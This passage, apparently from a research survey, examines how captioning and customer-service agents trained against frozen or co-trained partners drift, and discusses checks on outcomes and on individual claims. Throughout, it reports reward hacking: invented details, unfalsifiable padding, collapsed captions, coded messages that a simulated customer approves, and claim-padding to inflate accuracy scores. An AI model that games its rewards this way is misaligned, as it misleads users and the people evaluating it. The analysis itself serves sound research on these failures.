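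People understood the captions better after the reward training. Dessì and colleagues showed participants a caption and ten similar photographs, one of them the target, for 500 targets. Participants chose correctly 36.2% of the time with captions from before the training and 47.6% with captions from after it. They scored 42.8% with human captions, but these came from web pages and often made little sense elsewhere. One read "digital art selected for the #". The 11-point gain is well beyond sampling error, but the 5-point lead over the human captions could be chance.

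A caption could also help people while being false. In one case the captioner wrongly called a cartoon avatar a bird but mentioned its pink nose, and the participant picked the right picture. Success with a human listener is still an outcome check and doesn't guarantee that a message is true. Dessì and colleagues suggest alternating between several retrievers during training, so that the captioner is less likely to learn the quirks of any one of them.

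### A reader that cannot see the picture

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaced the matching score with a test of whether a language model that can't see the photograph can answer questions about it from the caption. If the caption is detailed and accurate, the model should be able to.

1. A large vision-language model writes multiple-choice questions about each photograph, with the answers.
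2. A smaller vision-language model tries each question with the photograph and without it. The researchers keep a question only if this model gets it right with the photograph and wrong without it, which removes questions that general knowledge can answer.
3. The speaker sees the photograph but not the questions, and writes a caption.
4. A frozen language model reads the caption and answers the questions, with the options in a new random order each time. The speaker's reward is the share of correct answers.

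This reader has no image, so it cannot use one to fill in what the caption leaves out or link a vague sentence with an image's brightness.

Across 11 sets of questions, a reader model using the 3-billion-parameter speaker's captions answered 39.9% correctly before the speaker was trained and 48.3% afterward, the same score as with captions from a 72-billion-parameter model. This reader was a fine-tuned version of the one that had supplied the reward, so it was not a true held-out listener. Better evidence comes from other vision models, which averaged 59.7% on 12 tests after training on a million of the new captions and 57.1% after training on a million captions from an earlier collection.

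On a subset of 20,000 photographs, one question per photograph raised the average from 40.6% to 48.0%, almost as much as three questions, which raised it to 48.5%. The speaker isn't given the question in advance, so training rewards it for describing everything.

Xing and colleagues also trained speakers on ratings from a model that was given both the photograph and the caption. One such model had been trained on short captions and gave them higher ratings, and the speaker's captions shrank until it wrote only ":description". Another gave higher ratings to long captions, and the speaker produced long passages unrelated to the photograph.

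### Details that no question asks about

Replacing the judge with questions gives the speaker a new incentive to guess. Suppose each question has four options and the speaker can't make out one detail. If it leaves the detail out, the reader guesses and is right 25% of the time. If it states its best guess, the reader is right whenever the speaker is. So stating the guess improves the expected score whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right, even if it is probably wrong. Inventing a detail that no question covers doesn't lower the score.

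Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CCCaption* that the reward kept rising during training while the captions became less correct. They attribute this to invented details that the questions didn't cover. They also tested the speaker from *CapRL* by splitting its captions into single claims and having a vision-language model check each claim against the image. The speaker scored 66.9, slightly below the 67.8 of the model it started from, and the drop appeared in seven of nine image collections.

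The number of false claims probably rose much more than this suggests. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found in *BalCapRL* that training increased this speaker's average caption length from 131 to 403 tokens. If the number of claims grew in proportion, a caption that once made ten claims, about three of them false, now makes about 31, about ten of them false.

It is harder to say whether the longer captions are better overall. On CapArena, a test in which a model compares captions in pairs, Ye and colleagues found that the training lowered the speaker's score from −34.0 to −50.6. On a version of the same test, Tang and colleagues found a rise from −6.9 to 17.6. The untrained model's score also differs between the studies, so their setups cannot have been the same. If the judge in one study preferred long captions, that would explain the conflict.

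*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the method, adds a limit on length. A caption gets full credit for length up to 2,048 tokens, then gradually less, and none above 3,072. This would stop a speaker from writing endlessly to try to cover every question, but it would not affect a caption of 403 tokens.

Tang and colleagues instead reward two qualities that they define for an image with a set of facts $B_x$ and a caption with a set of claims $B_y$:

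$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_y|}.$$

Nobody can list every fact in an image, so completeness is estimated from questions, as in *CapRL*. To measure correctness, a frozen vision-language model checks up to five claims from each caption against the image. Completeness has a weight of 0.05 and correctness 0.95.

These weights make guessing much less attractive. Suppose a caption makes four true claims, and the speaker considers adding a fifth that has probability $c$ of being right and answers one of five questions. On average, the extra claim changes the completeness part of the reward by $0.01(c - 0.25)$ and lowers the correctness part by $0.19(1-c)$. It therefore increases the total reward on average only if $c$ is above about 0.96, whereas the threshold would be 0.25 if only completeness counted.

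Tang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter speaker with each part of the reward alone and with both together. On a collection of images that contain text, neither part worked well without the other.

| Reward | Questions answered from the caption | Correctness of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
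| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone produced captions with much less information, because a speaker can avoid errors by leaving things out. Training with the combined reward improved both measures over the starting model, but correctness rose by less than one point. One reason may be that the claims were checked by Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model the speaker started from. If the speaker mistakes a bowl for a cup, its checker is likely to make the same mistake.

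### A fix for one exploit opens another

Ye and colleagues' own reward scored a caption on how many of its claims were correct, how much it covered of a reference caption by a stronger model, and how well it read. A claim counted as correct only if a person could point to the thing it described. They then removed parts of the reward to see what each one prevented.

| Version | Questions answered from the caption | CapArena | Tokens per caption |
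|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full reward | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No score for language quality | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No pointing rule | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

Without the score for language quality, more questions could be answered from the captions, but the captions grew to nearly three times their original length and did much worse in CapArena. Without the pointing rule, the speaker filled its captions with commentary. For example, it described a photograph of three stone blocks as a scene that "evokes a sense of calm and tranquility". Such sentences are fluent and hard to prove false, so they raised the reward while giving readers almost no information.

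Captions could also become too short. The full version gave credit for language quality only if the caption was between half and twice the length of the reference. Without this condition, captions shrank to 81 tokens on average, probably because a short caption has fewer chances to be wrong. An upper limit alone did not prevent this. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes the same kind of collapse in speakers that received one score for the whole caption, and reports that rewards based on individual claims avoided it.

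Reference captions contain errors too, and a speaker could learn to repeat them. *VCap* (2026) resolves each disagreement between the caption and the reference by checking the photograph, so the speaker loses reward for leaving something out only if the photograph shows it.

### When every message is true

These repairs all aim to make captions more accurate or more complete. Lazaridou and colleagues ran an experiment in which the speaker could send only fluent, true captions written by people, which shows what problems would remain if captions were perfectly accurate. In the full results, the gap between the partner and people widened as the reward changed more of the two models.

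| What the reward could change | Partner's success | People's success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the speaker chose a caption | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Also the speaker's picture network | 92% | 90% | +2 points |
| Also the listener's picture network | 96% | 88% | +8 points |

The gap changed by 12 points. Assuming 400 human judgements for each version, the standard error of that change is about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The drop in people's own success is less certain, with a standard error of about 2 points.

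A message check could not have prevented the gap from widening, because every message would have passed. Suppose a perfect check adds the same bonus $b$ to the reward for every true caption. The average effect of the bonus on the speaker's update is

$$\sum_m \pi(m)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(m) = b\, \nabla \sum_m \pi(m) = 0,$$

since the probabilities of all the messages always add up to 1. In this experiment, the check would have had no influence on what the speaker learned.

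A speaker and its partner can give true sentences a private meaning. Suppose that in both pictures Mike has a hat and Jenny is smiling. The speaker sends "Mike has a hat" if the target is the brighter picture and "Jenny is smiling" if it is the darker one. A partner that has learned this code always picks the right picture, but a person can only guess, because either sentence fits both pictures, and is right half the time. The speaker can choose from up to five true captions, so it could in principle distinguish five pictures this way without writing anything false.

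A check that compares the two pictures would catch the code. A frozen retriever that sees both would give each about half the probability after reading "Mike has a hat", so that message would get a lower reward than one that mentions the yellow hat. Dessì and colleagues' captioning study uses this kind of reward. But the retriever is itself a frozen listener, and it can be overconfident about messages it has not seen.

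### A changed flight and four messages

In a dialogue with a booking agent, the database takes the place of the photograph. Suppose a customer asks to move a Monday flight to Tuesday. The correct result is a seat on flight 318, Tuesday at 14:15, with a 40-dollar charge that the customer has approved. An outcome check compares the final database with this result. A message check compares each of the agent's claims with the record at the time of the claim.

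| What the agent writes | Outcome check | Message check | A real customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are on flight 318, Tuesday at 14:15." | Passes | Passes | Arrives on time |
| "You are on flight 318, Tuesday at 16:15." | Passes | Fails | Misses the flight |
| "Your new flight leaves at 14:15." | Passes | Passes | May come on the wrong day |
| "Let me look into that for you", which the simulated customer has learned to answer by approving the charge | Passes | Passes | Does not approve the charge, so the flight stays on Monday |

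The agent describes the new flight after changing the booking. Nothing it writes then can alter the database, so the outcome check passes the false time and the missing day as well as the clear message. If the agent had given a false time earlier and the customer had chosen a different flight because of it, the check would have caught the error.

The coded message works because the agent trained with a customer that adapted to it. The message makes no claim about the booking, so the message check has nothing to compare with the record. If the agent had used "Your seat is confirmed" as its signal before the customer had paid, the message check would have caught it, because the sentence would have been false. A frozen customer that takes English at face value would expose either signal, because it would wait for the agent to mention the charge and the database would never reach the correct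 state.

The vague message also gets past a frozen customer, because the change is already complete and the customer has nothing left to do. Its single claim is correct, but the message is incomplete in Tang and colleagues' sense. A customer needs the flight number, the day and the time, and the message gives only one of them. A text-only reader could detect this if it had to answer "On which day does the flight leave?" from the agent's messages. This check would share the main weakness of the captioning method, since a developer who forgot to ask about baggage would not find out that the agent never mentioned a new baggage fee.

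The message check misses some errors that the outcome check catches. If the agent books Wednesday by mistake and then writes "You are on the Wednesday flight", the message matches the record. A speaker rewarded only for accurate reports could do well by describing its own failures correctly.

### What a correct final state leaves untested

tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, relies mainly on an outcome check. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written company policy, and changes orders or flight bookings in a database. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. Some tasks also list information that the agent has to give the customer, such as a total price, and the benchmark looks for it in the agent's messages.

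Comparing databases treats different conversations equally if they end in the same correct booking, while comparing them with a reference conversation would penalise harmless differences in wording. The database comparison also prevents a judge's taste in style from affecting the result.

But the benchmark tests the agent's language only where it affects the database or contains a listed item. An agent that gives the wrong departure time after making the change is not penalized unless the time is on the list. Even then, a search for "14:15" would find it in "your flight no longer leaves at 14:15". The simulated customer is also a language model, so it may understand a request that would confuse a person. The reward Zeng and colleagues used to train their customer-service agent has the same limit, because it also depended on the database.

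### Comparing an agent's statements with the record

A developer could check an agent's statements much as Tang and colleagues check captions. One model splits each message into claims, a program looks up the matching field in the database for each claim, and the reward falls if they disagree. This should be more reliable than checking against a photograph, because the database holds the exact departure time, whereas a vision model has to infer what the photograph shows. But a language model still has to match "quarter past two" to 14:15, and a speaker could learn phrasings that it misreads.

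The developer also has to decide which state of the database to check against. "I have changed your booking" may be false when the agent writes it and true a minute later. A check against the final state would pass the sentence, even though the customer may have read it and left before the change went through.

Many claims that agents make have no corresponding field in the database. "Your refund should arrive within three days" is a prediction, and "the airline cancelled the flight because of the weather" gives a reason that the booking system may not record. If such claims pass automatically, the agent has an incentive to move towards statements that nobody can check, as the captioner did with its commentary on calm and tranquility. If they fail automatically, the agent will avoid giving useful advice.

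Scoring the share of claims that are true creates another loophole. An agent that makes two claims, one of them false, scores 50%. If it adds eight obviously true ones, such as the customer's name and the number of passengers, it scores 90% without correcting the false claim. Counting false claims instead removes the incentive to pad, but then an agent that makes no claims gets a perfect score. The developer therefore also has to test whether the customer received the information they needed.

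## What does a frozen partner cost in simulator quality?

A frozen simulated user keeps the mistakes it had when the agent's training began and cannot adapt as the agent changes. Its quality at the start clearly matters, since an agent does better with people and with unfamiliar simulators if its simulated user learned from human conversations. It is much less clear how much an agent would gain if its simulated user kept learning, because recent studies compare frozen users only with other frozen users.

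### How a fixed user falls short

Phan and colleagues give an example of a mistake that a frozen simulator keeps making. A customer who dislikes sharing personal details wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available. The person who played this customer asked, "Why do you need my name and ZIP code?", then gave both and went on with the request. The researchers' 9-billion-parameter simulator, MIMESIS, kept refusing, offered only the order number, and finally asked for a transfer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details straight away.

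If the shop requires identification, an agent trained with the stubborn customer fails this task however well it explains the request, while one trained with the compliant customer never has to explain it. Neither learns to reassure a wary person, and longer training doesn't help because the customer's behaviour never changes.

A simulator that is accurate on conversations like those it learned from can also fail when the agent starts sending different kinds of messages. Suppose the simulator learned from conversations in which assistants asked one question at a time. During training, the agent learns to save turns by sending a single message: "Please confirm your order number, your reason, your refund method and the 15-dollar fee." The simulator's data contains no such message, and it replies "Yes, that's all fine", as users in the data often did when asked to confirm something. The agent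 now has approval for the fee and earns the reward, although a real customer might have answered the first three points and overlooked the fee.

The remaining problem is that a fixed user doesn't become harder as the agent improves. For example, a simulated customer might want to return a jacket, give the order number in the opening message and accept whatever the agent says about the deadline. At first the agent sometimes forgets to look up the order. Once it always remembers, it learns nothing more from this customer.

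The size of this effect depends on how the agent learns. Phan and colleagues had the agent attempt each task eight times and compared the attempts, as did Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*. An attempt with reward $R_i$ gets the credit

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the spread of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every credit is zero and the group teaches the agent nothing. With a success rate $s$, this happens with probability $s^8 + (1-s)^8$. That is less than 1% when the agent succeeds half the time, 66% when it succeeds 95% of the time, and 92% at a success rate of 99%. The same holds at the other end, so a customer who almost never cooperates wastes as much training as one who always does.

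In most current experiments, the tasks are still far from easy for the agent. After training with MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues' agent never scored above 26 out of 100 on their customer-service tasks with a new simulated user. Fixed difficulty would be a bigger drawback with a stronger agent or easier tasks.

### Two costs that need different experiments

A poor simulator and a simulator that nobody updates can both produce an agent that fails with people, but it takes different experiments to measure the two costs. Let $S(u, \text{frozen})$ be an agent's success with real people after it trains with a simulator $u$ that stays fixed, and $S(u, \text{updated})$ its success if the simulator keeps learning. The cost of starting with a poor simulator instead of a good one is

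$$S(u_{\text{good}}, \text{frozen}) - S(u_{\text{poor}}, \text{frozen}),$$

and the cost of freezing is

$$S(u, \text{updated}) - S(u, \text{frozen}).$$

Freezing a simulator can leave it more realistic than updating it would, because a simulator that learns along with the agent may drift away from human behaviour. Measuring the effect of freezing requires training two agents that start with the same simulator, one with the simulator frozen and one with it updated. Phan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues, and Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, all kept the simulator fixed in every comparison, so their results are evidence about the quality of the starting simulator.

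### A customer who makes the task too easy

Phan and colleagues measured how much simulators distort the difficulty of a task. They had GPT-5.5 attempt the customer-service tasks in tau-bench and varied only who played the customer. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users. When frontier models played the customer, it succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time, about 20 points more often than with real users. Small general-purpose models instead lowered the success rate, to about 49% with Qwen3.5-9B and 48% with Qwen3.5-4B, both openly available. With simulators trained specifically to imitate users, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

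The frontier models probably made the tasks easier because their developers trained them to be helpful assistants. As simulated users, they make clear requests, answer every question and notice mistakes. In another of Phan and colleagues' examples, an assistant told a learner of English that it had corrected some missing commas, but its corrections contained no commas. The real learner thanked it, while three frontier models playing the learner all questioned the inconsistency. An agent that trains with such users can rely on them to catch its errors, which many people would not do.

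MIMESIS learned to play a user in three stages. It first learned to predict what a person says next, using 21.2 million examples from 62 conversation collections. It then learned from 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for behaving like a person in a range of tasks. One of these covered 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by an unstated standard.

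On tau-bench, success with MIMESIS and success with real users differed by an average of 0.069 across levels of task difficulty, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. But a judge model could still tell MIMESIS conversations from human ones about 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The agent in the tau-bench test did not learn from any of these customers, so the test shows how accurate the simulators were with GPT-5.5's way of talking, but not how accurate MIMESIS would remain after another agent had trained with it. Phan and colleagues could repeat the test with an agent trained with MIMESIS, comparing its success rate with MIMESIS to its success rate with people. If the gap between the two had grown, the agent would have moved into conversations that the simulator handles badly.

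### Nine unfamiliar users

Phan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with the same method to find out whether a more realistic user produces a better agent. One copy trained with GPT-5.5 as the user and the other with a frozen MIMESIS. Both trained on five kinds of task and were tested on these and three others, with nine simulators that neither had trained with. The table gives overall scores. One kind of task has scores above 100, so a point in the table is not a percentage point of success.

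| User in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS plus coaching notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.6 | 29.8 | 32.1 |
| Osim-8B | 25.7 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 27.0 | 30.7 | 32.5 |
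| Sotopia-7B | 24.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| Average | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS did better overall with every user, even with GPT-5.6, a successor to the other agent's training partner. But the results varied a lot between tasks. In the FunctionGym environment, the average score rose from about 6 to about 21, and the agent trained with MIMESIS was ahead with all nine users. In the TurtleGym environment, it was behind with six of the nine. In the customer-service tasks, it was ahead with five, level with two and behind with two.

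The persuasion tasks show most clearly how badly an agent can overfit to one frozen user. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in these tasks, so the averages cover the other eight users. The untrained agent averaged about 44. After training with GPT-5.5, which included practice at persuasion, it averaged about 35 and did worse with all eight. After training with MIMESIS it averaged about 44, so the better simulator seems to have prevented the loss without producing any gain. Practising four other kinds of task at the same time may also have made the agent less persuasive, but that would apply to both trained versions.

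The last column of the table shows results from a method that gets more information from the same frozen user. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each reply, and a coaching model uses the thought and the reply to write a short note on what the agent could have done better. Training then gives extra weight to the words in the agent's message to which a copy of the agent assigns a higher probability after reading the note. Scores rose with all nine users. A frozen simulator may provide more useful training information than the task reward conveys, but its thoughts are guesses about what a person would think, and any errors in them carry over into the notes.

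No people talked to the trained agents, so the results show only that the benefit carries over to other simulators. The nine simulators can also share a fault, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. In the tau-bench test, the three frontier models were within 2 points of one another but about 20 points away from people.

### Does a better simulator help with people?

Suh and colleagues tested this by training several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, varying only the simulated user. The training method, the starting model and the two judge models that scored each conversation stayed the same. Each conversation had up to five user messages. The judges knew what the user wanted, but the assistant had to find out.

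Four simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three followed instructions to act as a user. The plain version made up the whole conversation, the second began from a real person's opening message, and the third also received a short personality description such as "Be Impatient". The fourth, which I will call the learned user, was trained on the human side of about 269,000 real conversations with chatbots.

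| Assistant trained with | Score with plain role-playing user | Score with learned user | Score with second learned user | Checklist items met on real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting model) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 51.1% |
| Plain role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 53.6% |
| Role-playing user, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 | 56.6% |
| Role-playing user, real first message and personality | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 57.7% |
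| Learned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 61.5% |

The second learned user had trained on later conversations with different chatbots, and no assistant interacted with it during training. The last column comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A different group of models judged these answers.

All four trained assistants look almost equally good with the plain role-playing user, and their differences appear only with a user that behaves more like a person. Suh and colleagues found that the gap between the assistant trained with the learned user and one trained with a role-playing user widened as conversations with the learned user went on. They compare this to how small errors build up once a model is outside its training conditions.

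In the test with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. On each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better one. They preferred the assistant trained with the learned user to the starting model 58.1% of the time (95% range 54.3% to 61.8%), and to the assistant trained with the plain role-playing user 57.3% of the time. The assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the starting model in only 50.6% of comparisons, so its training brought no measurable benefit.

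The same assistant had improved by 12 points with both learned users, neither of which it had encountered in training. Part of that improvement probably came from the judges, since the models that scored these conversations had also supplied the training reward. On WildBench, with other judges, the assistant beat the starting model only 55.4% of the time. Progress with an unfamiliar simulator can therefore overstate progress with people, which weakens any conclusion from Phan and colleagues' nine simulators about how their agent would do in real use.

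A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from people. When Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter role-playing user with a newer one of 32 billion, the resulting assistant beat the earlier one 52.3% of the time, which could be chance. The same increase in size for the user that had learned from people gave a win rate of 56.8%. A stronger model writes more fluent messages, but that doesn't make it better at imitating a person.

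### When the agent leaves the simulator's data behind

The learned user in this study was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, but it had to answer an assistant that kept changing. Suh and colleagues warn that such an assistant can steer conversations into situations the simulator has never seen, where the simulator's replies become unrealistic and the assistant can learn to exploit them. One known symptom is that learned users sometimes repeat their previous message, so the researchers discarded repeated messages and generated new ones with more randomness.

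The results show little sign that the assistant exploited the learned user. If it had relied on that user's peculiarities, its lead over the other assistants should have shrunk with the second learned user, but its lead over the runner-up grew from 2.2 points to 6.0. However, both learned users came from the same method, so they may react to strange messages in similar ways.

One remedy the researchers propose is to keep the simulated stretches short. The developer cuts off a real conversation at some point and lets the simulator supply only the next few replies. If each simulated reply has a 90% chance of being one that a person might give, a sequence of two replies is entirely realistic 81% of the time, and a sequence of four 66% of the time. The researchers had already taken a small step in this direction by starting conversations with the learned user from real opening messages.

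Short stretches of simulation make it harder for an agent to learn actions that help later. Suppose a customer asks for a flight to London, and the simulation ends after one more reply. If the agent asks "Which airport?", it has booked nothing by then and gets no reward. Guessing Heathrow is sometimes right, so it gets more reward on average, and the agent learns not to ask.

Another remedy is to estimate how uncertain the simulator is. A developer could train several simulators separately and compare their replies to the same message. If three replies approve the 15-dollar fee and two are questions about what it is for, the message is probably outside what the simulators were trained on, and the developer could end the conversation or reduce the reward. This would miss a mistake that all the simulators share, as would the groups of listeners in the shapes game. Suh and colleagues describe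 both remedies but do not test whether they protect an agent.

They also suggest collecting new human conversations with the improved assistant and retraining the simulator on them. This addresses the cause but brings back the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Users who leave things out

Bao and colleagues tried to prepare an agent for people by making the fixed user, gpt-oss-120b playing a customer, harder to work with. A program replaced each sentence of the customer's reply, with a set probability, by a note that it was inaudible. The customer's context still contained its full message, with no sign of what the agent had missed. The customer's knowledge and goals stayed the same, and only the amount that reached the agent changed.

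The table gives the success of Qwen3.5-4B on ToolWOZ, a benchmark of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. The results in the last two rows come from a different learning method.

| Customer during training | Success when the agent hears everything | Success when it loses 40% of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Nothing lost | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% lost | 85.9% | 74.8% |
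| Loss rising from 0 to 40% | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Mixture of 0, 20 and 40% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Nothing lost, new method | 88.1% | 80.8% |
| 40% lost, new method | 87.1% | 81.5% |

Every agent did worse when some of the customer's sentences were missing, and under the standard method, training with missing sentences hardly helped. The gain from the mixture, about 3 points, is smaller than the 6-point spread among three runs of a single configuration. On tau²-bench, a successor of tau-bench, the agent trained with a fully audible customer fell from 53.9% to 41.2% when 40% of the customer's sentences were missing. The agent trained with the same share missing did no better under that condition, at 39.2%, and did worse than the other agent when both heard every sentence.

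The row with rising loss is the closest these studies come to a user who becomes more difficult during training. It raised success with the unclear customer by less than one point. But the difficulty followed a fixed timetable regardless of what the agent could already do, and the customer behaved the same way throughout, so this is only weak evidence about a simulator that learns to find the agent's weak points.

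Asking more questions didn't solve the problem either. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agents ask about five times as often after a loss, but their success changed by less than 2 points. The researchers also went back to 150 moments in conversations where a needed detail seemed to have disappeared. Restoring the customer's full reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the customer once to repeat the reply recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases where a later audit confirmed what was missing.

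The standard method gives every message in a successful conversation the same credit, including the unhelpful ones. Bao and colleagues instead had the agent write down what the task needs, what is still missing and what its last actions achieved. They then compared moments from different attempts that had reached the same written situation. If the agent asks for a missing date in one attempt and succeeds, but searches without it in another and fails, the question gets extra credit. An agent trained this way with only a fully audible customer served the unclear customer better than any agent trained by the standard method.

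The result suggests that the learning method causes some problems that seem to come from the simulator. The two groups of agents also started differently, because the new method began with a short imitation stage that the standard runs skipped. The 4-billion-parameter results with the new method come from single runs. All the customers were simulated. Real people don't signal when they leave something out, so the agent has to notice the omission on its own.

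### What would updating the simulator change?

The cost of not updating a simulated user depends on what the update would teach it. Suppose that 60% of real customers give their order number without being asked, and that the simulated customer does so with probability $g = 0.7$. The agent succeeds 95% of the time when it has the number and 50% when it has to ask for it, so its success rate is

$$0.95g + 0.5(1-g) = 0.5 + 0.45g.$$

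If the simulator is also trained on shared success, its reward rises with $g$, and training would eventually push it to a customer who always gives the number, an error of 0.4. If it is rewarded when the agent fails, training would eventually push it to a customer who never gives the number, an error of 0.6. Freezing the simulator leaves the error at 0.1. Only an update that compares the simulator with people would bring $g$ back to 0.6.

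The adversarial version is attractive because it lets difficulty rise with the agent's skill. The health-coaching study that trains a coach and a simulated client together is an attempt at this. But a more difficult client is not necessarily more like a human one, and the agent may train on objections that people never raise.

Direct comparisons of one-sided and joint training come mostly from older, simpler tasks. In Das and colleagues' photograph game and in the translation game, pairs did better when both sides learned from the reward. These gains measure how well a pair works together and don't show whether a person could take the partner's place.

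Suh and colleagues summarise 2019 work by Carroll and others on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in which an agent trained with a model imitating human players could coordinate with actual people. Agents that develop together in a population may instead settle on conventions that people can't follow. This suggests that a fixed partner based on human behaviour can prepare an agent for people better than a partner that keeps adapting to it. Overcooked involves no conversation, so the result doesn't show how much a dialogue agent would gain or lose from training with a fixed partner.

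## Can the partner be updated now and then without drift returning?

A developer can occasionally update the partner without bringing drift back if each update ties the partner to human language. Training the speaker and partner in turns does not do this. Adding human examples to the training does, but only for the words those examples cover. Refitting a simulated user to new conversations with people should do it for the situations in those conversations. Other methods slow drift without new human data, but the evidence for them is mixed.

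### Taking turns at learning

Before training their bots on photographs, Das and colleagues tried alternation in a small test, freezing one bot while the other learned and then swapping them. The answering bot saw one of 64 objects, which differed in shape, colour and style, with four options for each. The questioning bot had to name two of these attributes after asking two questions. Each question was a single symbol, X, Y or Z, and each answer was 1, 2, 3 or 4. Both bots earned 1 if the questioner got the attributes right and −1 otherwise.

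The pair soon reached the best possible result using a private code. The questioner sent X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answer 1 after X meant purple. There are 6 ways to match three symbols with three attributes, and 24 ways to match four answers with the four options for each attribute, so $6 \times 24^3 = 82{,}944$ codes would have worked equally well.

These symbols had no meaning at the start, so the test cannot show whether alternation makes bots that are already fluent in English drift. It does show that a pair can still develop a private code when one side is frozen at a time. During its turn, each bot learns to suit the other's current behavior, which the other learned from the same reward.

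Training the two in turns can even do harm in the game with the circle and the square. If both learn at once, the fluent speaker with $p = 0.95$ and the poor listener with $q = 0.3$ settle on English. If they take long turns and the speaker goes first, the speaker learns the swapped code from the frozen listener, and the listener then learns it from the frozen speaker. If the listener goes first, both end up with English. Very short turns come close to ordinary co-training.

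### Mixing in human examples

Lewis and colleagues' negotiator kept most of its English while it made one update on human dialogues for every four on reward. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared several such schedules. In their main game, a listener picked one of ten photographs from an English description. They scored the listener on how well it did with an "expert" who used English as people do. The listener was therefore the model they wanted to keep able to understand human English, and the speaker it trained with was its practice partner.

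They tried these schedules:

- The pair learned from human captions until it stopped improving, then practised together on the reward.
- Each update was drawn at random, either from human captions or from practice.
- Blocks of practice alternated with blocks of human captions.
- The blocks alternated in the same way, but the speaker stayed frozen after its initial training on captions.
- The blocks alternated, and the speaker was frozen about half the time.

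The schedule with captions only at the beginning did much worse than the others. Freezing the speaker helped slightly, which the researchers attribute to less drift during practice. But the differences among the schedules that kept returning to human captions were small, and the researchers doubt that the ranking would hold in another setting.

Under the alternating schedule, the listener's success with the expert usually fell after a block of practice and rose after a block of captions, ending higher than before. So a developer who tests the partner at the wrong moment in the cycle could miss the drift or exaggerate it.

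In a smaller test, the pair had to agree on ten words for ten objects, with human-style examples for only four of the words. When the examples came first, the pair settled on sensible uses for the other six words during practice. When practice came first, the examples corrected only the four words they covered. The rest of the invented code stayed the same, so different words ended up standing for the same object. A partner that has already drifted may therefore need examples of everything it has got wrong.

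The two-word game shows how much human data is enough. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on human examples relative to the reward. With $p$ and $q$ as before, the speaker's log-odds of using the English word change at the rate

$$(1-p)\left[p(2q-1) + \alpha\right],$$

and the listener's follow the same formula with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Without human examples, a pair with $p = q$ needs to start above 0.5 to reach English. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs to start above about 0.36, and a pair that starts lower gets stuck using the English word about 14% of the time. If $\alpha$ is above 1/8, every pair ends up with English. A word that never appears in the human examples has $\alpha = 0$, so it gets no protection at all.

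Lu and colleagues varied this weight in the translation game of Lee and colleagues. At a weight of 0.1, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English still drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift, with German gains of about 11.7 and 9.0 points. The weight of 1 therefore stopped the drift with almost no loss in the German gain, although Lu and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between the two languages.

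### A copy that practises and an original that imitates

Lu and colleagues proposed Seeded Iterated Learning to update both the speaker and its partner without going back to the human data. The method is based on research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before.

1. The researchers train a speaker and a listener on human text. These are the students.
2. They copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
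3. The teachers practise the task together for a limited number of updates, as in ordinary co-training.
4. The teacher speaker writes messages for many examples, choosing the most probable word at each point.
5. The student speaker learns to imitate these messages, again for a limited number of updates.
6. The researchers freeze the student speaker while the student listener learns to do the task with it.
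7. They discard the teachers, copy the improved students and repeat the cycle.

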